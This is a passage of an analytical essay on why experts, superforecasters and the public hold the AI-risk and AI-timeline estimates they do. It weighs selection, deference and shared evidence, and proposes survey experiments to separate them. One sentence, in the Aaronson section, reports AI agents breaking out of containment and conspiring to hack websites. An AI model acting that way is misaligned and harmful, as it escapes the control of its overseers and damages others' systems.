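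Selection can have a very large effect in other settings. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, and a median between 40% and 60%. The question differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the event itself can't explain the gap, and much of it must come from who chose to attend.

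Language models don't have the friendships or careers that might influence the estimates of people in the AI-risk community. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the results of putting the same AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' estimates (2026) came to about 10%, and longer reasoning barely changed them. These results add very little evidence about the risk. The models are an extreme case of many answers drawn from few sources, because they learned from overlapping collections of text that presumably included many people's published p(doom) figures.

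### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a study, known as LEAP, that can follow opinion more closely. Its launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The institute didn't recruit the panel around extinction. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks), along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

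In May and June 2026 the panel gave probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe on the scale used in the XPT, so its answers can be compared with those from the XPT.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

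The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 resemble those of the XPT's superforecasters when they assume slow AI progress, and those of the XPT's AI experts when they assume rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Much of the 2022 disagreement about catastrophe could therefore have come from different expectations of how capable AI would become, even if nobody in either group copied other members' figures. The match may also be a coincidence, since different people made the two sets of forecasts four years apart.

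The panel's answers are also partly consistent with selection. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of occupations than the XPT's AI experts, and their median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 assuming rapid progress is slightly lower than the 12% the XPT's AI experts gave without that assumption. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports only the experts' answers to this question, so it is unclear whether superforecasters still disagree with them. The question is also about catastrophe, while the larger dispute has been about extinction.

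Experts and superforecasters both consider the much smaller AI disaster more likely than not by 2050, but the public put its probability at 35%. On this question, both groups were more worried than the public.

### Prominent people who changed their minds

Surveys record people's views, but a person's history can show what changed their mind. The best-known cases are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought it would take 30 to 50 years or more for machines to become smarter than people. In July, Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and Hinton had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or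 decades.

Selection can't explain either case, because both men had spent their careers building the technology. Copying is possible but doesn't fit the timing very well. Hinton had known about the arguments for years. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom, in a conversation reported in the New Yorker, that he expected AI no sooner than 2070, and he was already gloomy about how people would use it. If hearing from a prominent person who worried about AI had been enough to change his mind about the urgency, it should have done so then. By 2023 the technology had changed. Hinton said that chatbots had surprised him, and he had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains because many copies of a program can share what each one learns.

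People's explanations of why they changed their minds aren't entirely reliable, since someone swayed by a friend may sincerely credit the evidence. Hinton and Bengio had been friends and colleagues for decades and spoke out within months of each other, so their two changes of mind are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. LeCun had the same training and the same award, and had seen the same chatbots, but he continued to dismiss the danger. This suggests that neither the evidence nor the friendship was enough by itself to determine someone's view.

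The reasons they gave also explain a change in dates better than they explain a particular p(doom). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. Progress in chatbots can explain why his estimate went up, but not why it rose to 20% rather than 5% or 60%. A person can respond to new evidence and still take the rough size of the number from other people.

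A change of mind is more convincing if the person said beforehand what would cause it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to providing an example in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues thought an AI takeover without warning was wildly implausible. They said the time to panic would come when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he has changed his view accordingly. He complains that other people respond to each new achievement by denying they ever doubted it, then name another that would really change their minds.

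This is evidence that Aaronson was responding to events, because no one's opinion is part of his test. But he is recalling the test two decades later, and he spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, so he had plenty of contact with concerned experts in the meantime. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because pioneers who begin to fear their own inventions make headlines more often than worried researchers who gradually relax.

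### How estimates moved between 2022 and 2026

When many people revise their estimates at once, they may be responding to the same news or following the same leader. People who started above the leader's figure can help show which. Suppose a well-known forecaster says 50%, and two others start at 10% and 80%.

| Starting estimate | After evidence that triples the odds | After moving halfway towards the leader, in log-odds |
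|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |

The person who started at 10% ends up with the same estimate whether they respond to the evidence or to the leader. The person who started at 80% raises their estimate in response to the evidence but lowers it in response to the leader.

Between the AI Impacts surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, researchers saw both new evidence, from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and warnings from Hinton and Bengio. Their forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. In the previous six years, it had moved by only one. But the median answers to two questions about extinction stayed at 5% and 10%, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

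So these researchers apparently responded to the new systems and didn't defer much to the field's two most famous converts. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two answered much like the rest. The median for an extremely bad outcome had also been 5% in 2016, and a separate survey in 2019, with somewhat different respondents, found 2%. Better AI had changed researchers' forecasts of when powerful systems would arrive far more than their estimates of how dangerous those systems would be.

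The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared answers that the same LEAP panellists gave in summer 2025 and nine months later. The panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
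| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between them halved. This would be expected if both groups followed the news and superforecasters had more to correct. Superforecasters may also have deferred to the experts' expertise, especially as the institute publishes LEAP's results and panellists could have looked them up. Individual changes varied widely, with 15% of experts and superforecasters going up and 11% going down by more than a level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. People would converge from both sides like this if they copied a common figure, but also if their extreme first answers were partly due to chance.

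The same panel also shows that separate groups can agree closely when they share good data. Panellists used METR's public measurements to forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The public presumably hadn't copied the other groups, but all three had the same starting figure of 1.5 hours and a visible trend. A model from Anthropic reached just over three hours before the survey closed, so all three groups had probably underestimated progress. On the harder question of when AI would reach eight hours, their medians spread out again, to 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

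A more dramatic revision came in November 2026, after METR published the results of three months spent inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

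In August, the AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts had hardly changed. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone on the team now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a leading company's human researchers. Their biggest single reason was the METR report. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting model, the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%.

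Kokotajlo's revision is the best evidence that the team didn't simply drift towards one another's views. He already had the earliest forecast on the team, with a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029, so drift should have moved him later, but he moved earlier. Still, six people who work together and revise after reading one report can't count as six independent confirmations of it. Several of their methods also used data from Anthropic, including its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them, so a mistake about the company could affect most of the results.

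Others revised too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were going too far, too fast. He put the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed to hear from three people at METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress.

His question is about the difference between evidence and deference. If the facts were already public and people changed their views only when a trusted organisation repeated them, they were responding partly to who was speaking. METR also has close ties to the people it persuaded. It grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who gave a series of urgent lectures that month. Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's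 *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). On the other hand, AI companies gain from exaggerating their progress, so confirmation from an outside group with access to the company is new evidence, and it gave readers who had discounted the companies' claims a good reason to change their views.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind during the same weeks. He once said on the Limitless Podcast that the chance of AGI by 2040 was 60%, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

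Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. AI had gone from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in autumn 2026. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had thought AI was about 27 years away from solving a problem of that kind. Nearly everyone had been wrong by decades, so we would expect many people to revise their estimates sharply at the same time even if they never spoke to one another.

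Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of whom they know, but getting from proofs to the rest of Patel's forecast takes a further argument. He reasons that AI research, like the mathematics AI is best at, consists largely of well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge. Other people may well have helped him develop this argument. He says he had been debating the question for months, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

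Patel doesn't seem to have simply adopted his friends' position, though. He worked out which of his old objections still hold, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he were just copying their conclusion. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less useful at work. He still rejects the idea that models like GPT-6 should already be able to automate all office work.

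Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, belongs to the same circle and has seen the same results. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil keeps a median of 2040 for full automation. He gives roughly a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The reason they give for the difference is that Kokotajlo thinks AI could probably speed up its own development enormously with a fixed supply of computing power, while Erdil finds the evidence for this too weak.

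Patel and Erdil's disagreement is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to conform. Patel debated these questions with both sides and changed his view a lot, but Erdil didn't come to agree with him. Erdil may have changed his view too, since a 2025 episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, although AGI and full automation aren't quite the same thing. If so, two people who began with different outlooks both moved in the direction of the evidence and still disagreed widely. That fits shared evidence better than copying.

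All of this concerns forecasts of when AI will advance. Those forecasts can improve through public evidence while forecasters' estimates of extinction still depend on people they trust and arguments they already know.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

A better study would start by asking each participant for two probabilities, an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, and for the names of any people or reports that account for the difference. Heavy deference would make the second set of probabilities cluster much more tightly than the first. The comparison would also show which group defers more. The XPT's first-stage forecasts are the closest existing data. The method would probably underestimate influence, because people find it hard to set aside what they have learned from friends.

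Experimenters could measure the effect of published figures by deciding at random who sees them. Some respondents would see no figure, some 0.4% and some 20%. Half of those who see a figure would also see a well-known name attached to it. The effect of the bare number would measure anchoring, and any further effect of the name would measure deference. Random assignment avoids the problem that Shalizi and Thomas identified, because what respondents see wouldn't depend on their friends or personality.

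If estimates typically differ by a factor of ten, such an experiment would need about 175 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold shift. The XPT, with 32 AI experts, was far too small. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents and already assigned different question wordings at random, so it could easily add this test.

Grace and colleagues report that in a Forecasting Research Institute study of the public, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who saw example odds of other unlikely events gave much lower answers. The examples weren't other people's estimates of AI risk, and the respondents weren't experts, who may have firmer views. But the effect is large enough that it's worth finding out how firm experts' views are.

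To learn how the AI-safety community affects its members' p(doom), researchers would have to track people from before they join. Training programmes in AI safety often have more good applicants than places. A programme could hold a lottery among applicants it considers equally good, and ask everyone in the lottery for their p(doom) at the start and again after one and three years.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
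|---|---|
| Both groups start high and stay there | Selection |
| Both groups rise equally | Shared evidence from public events |
| Only those admitted rise | Something about the programme |

Researchers have used parts of this design. The Harvard organisers surveyed their audience before and after an event, LEAP follows the same people for months, and Scott Alexander assigned essays to his readers roughly at random and followed up a month later. None of these studies followed people as they joined the community.

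Even the lottery would not show whether a programme changed people's estimates through its arguments or through contact with others there. To separate the two, a further group could receive the readings and lectures at home, without meeting the other participants or the staff. If this group's estimates rose as much as the attendees', the arguments would be responsible. If only the attendees became more worried, the cause would be their contact with others, which might have created social pressure but might also have answered their objections.
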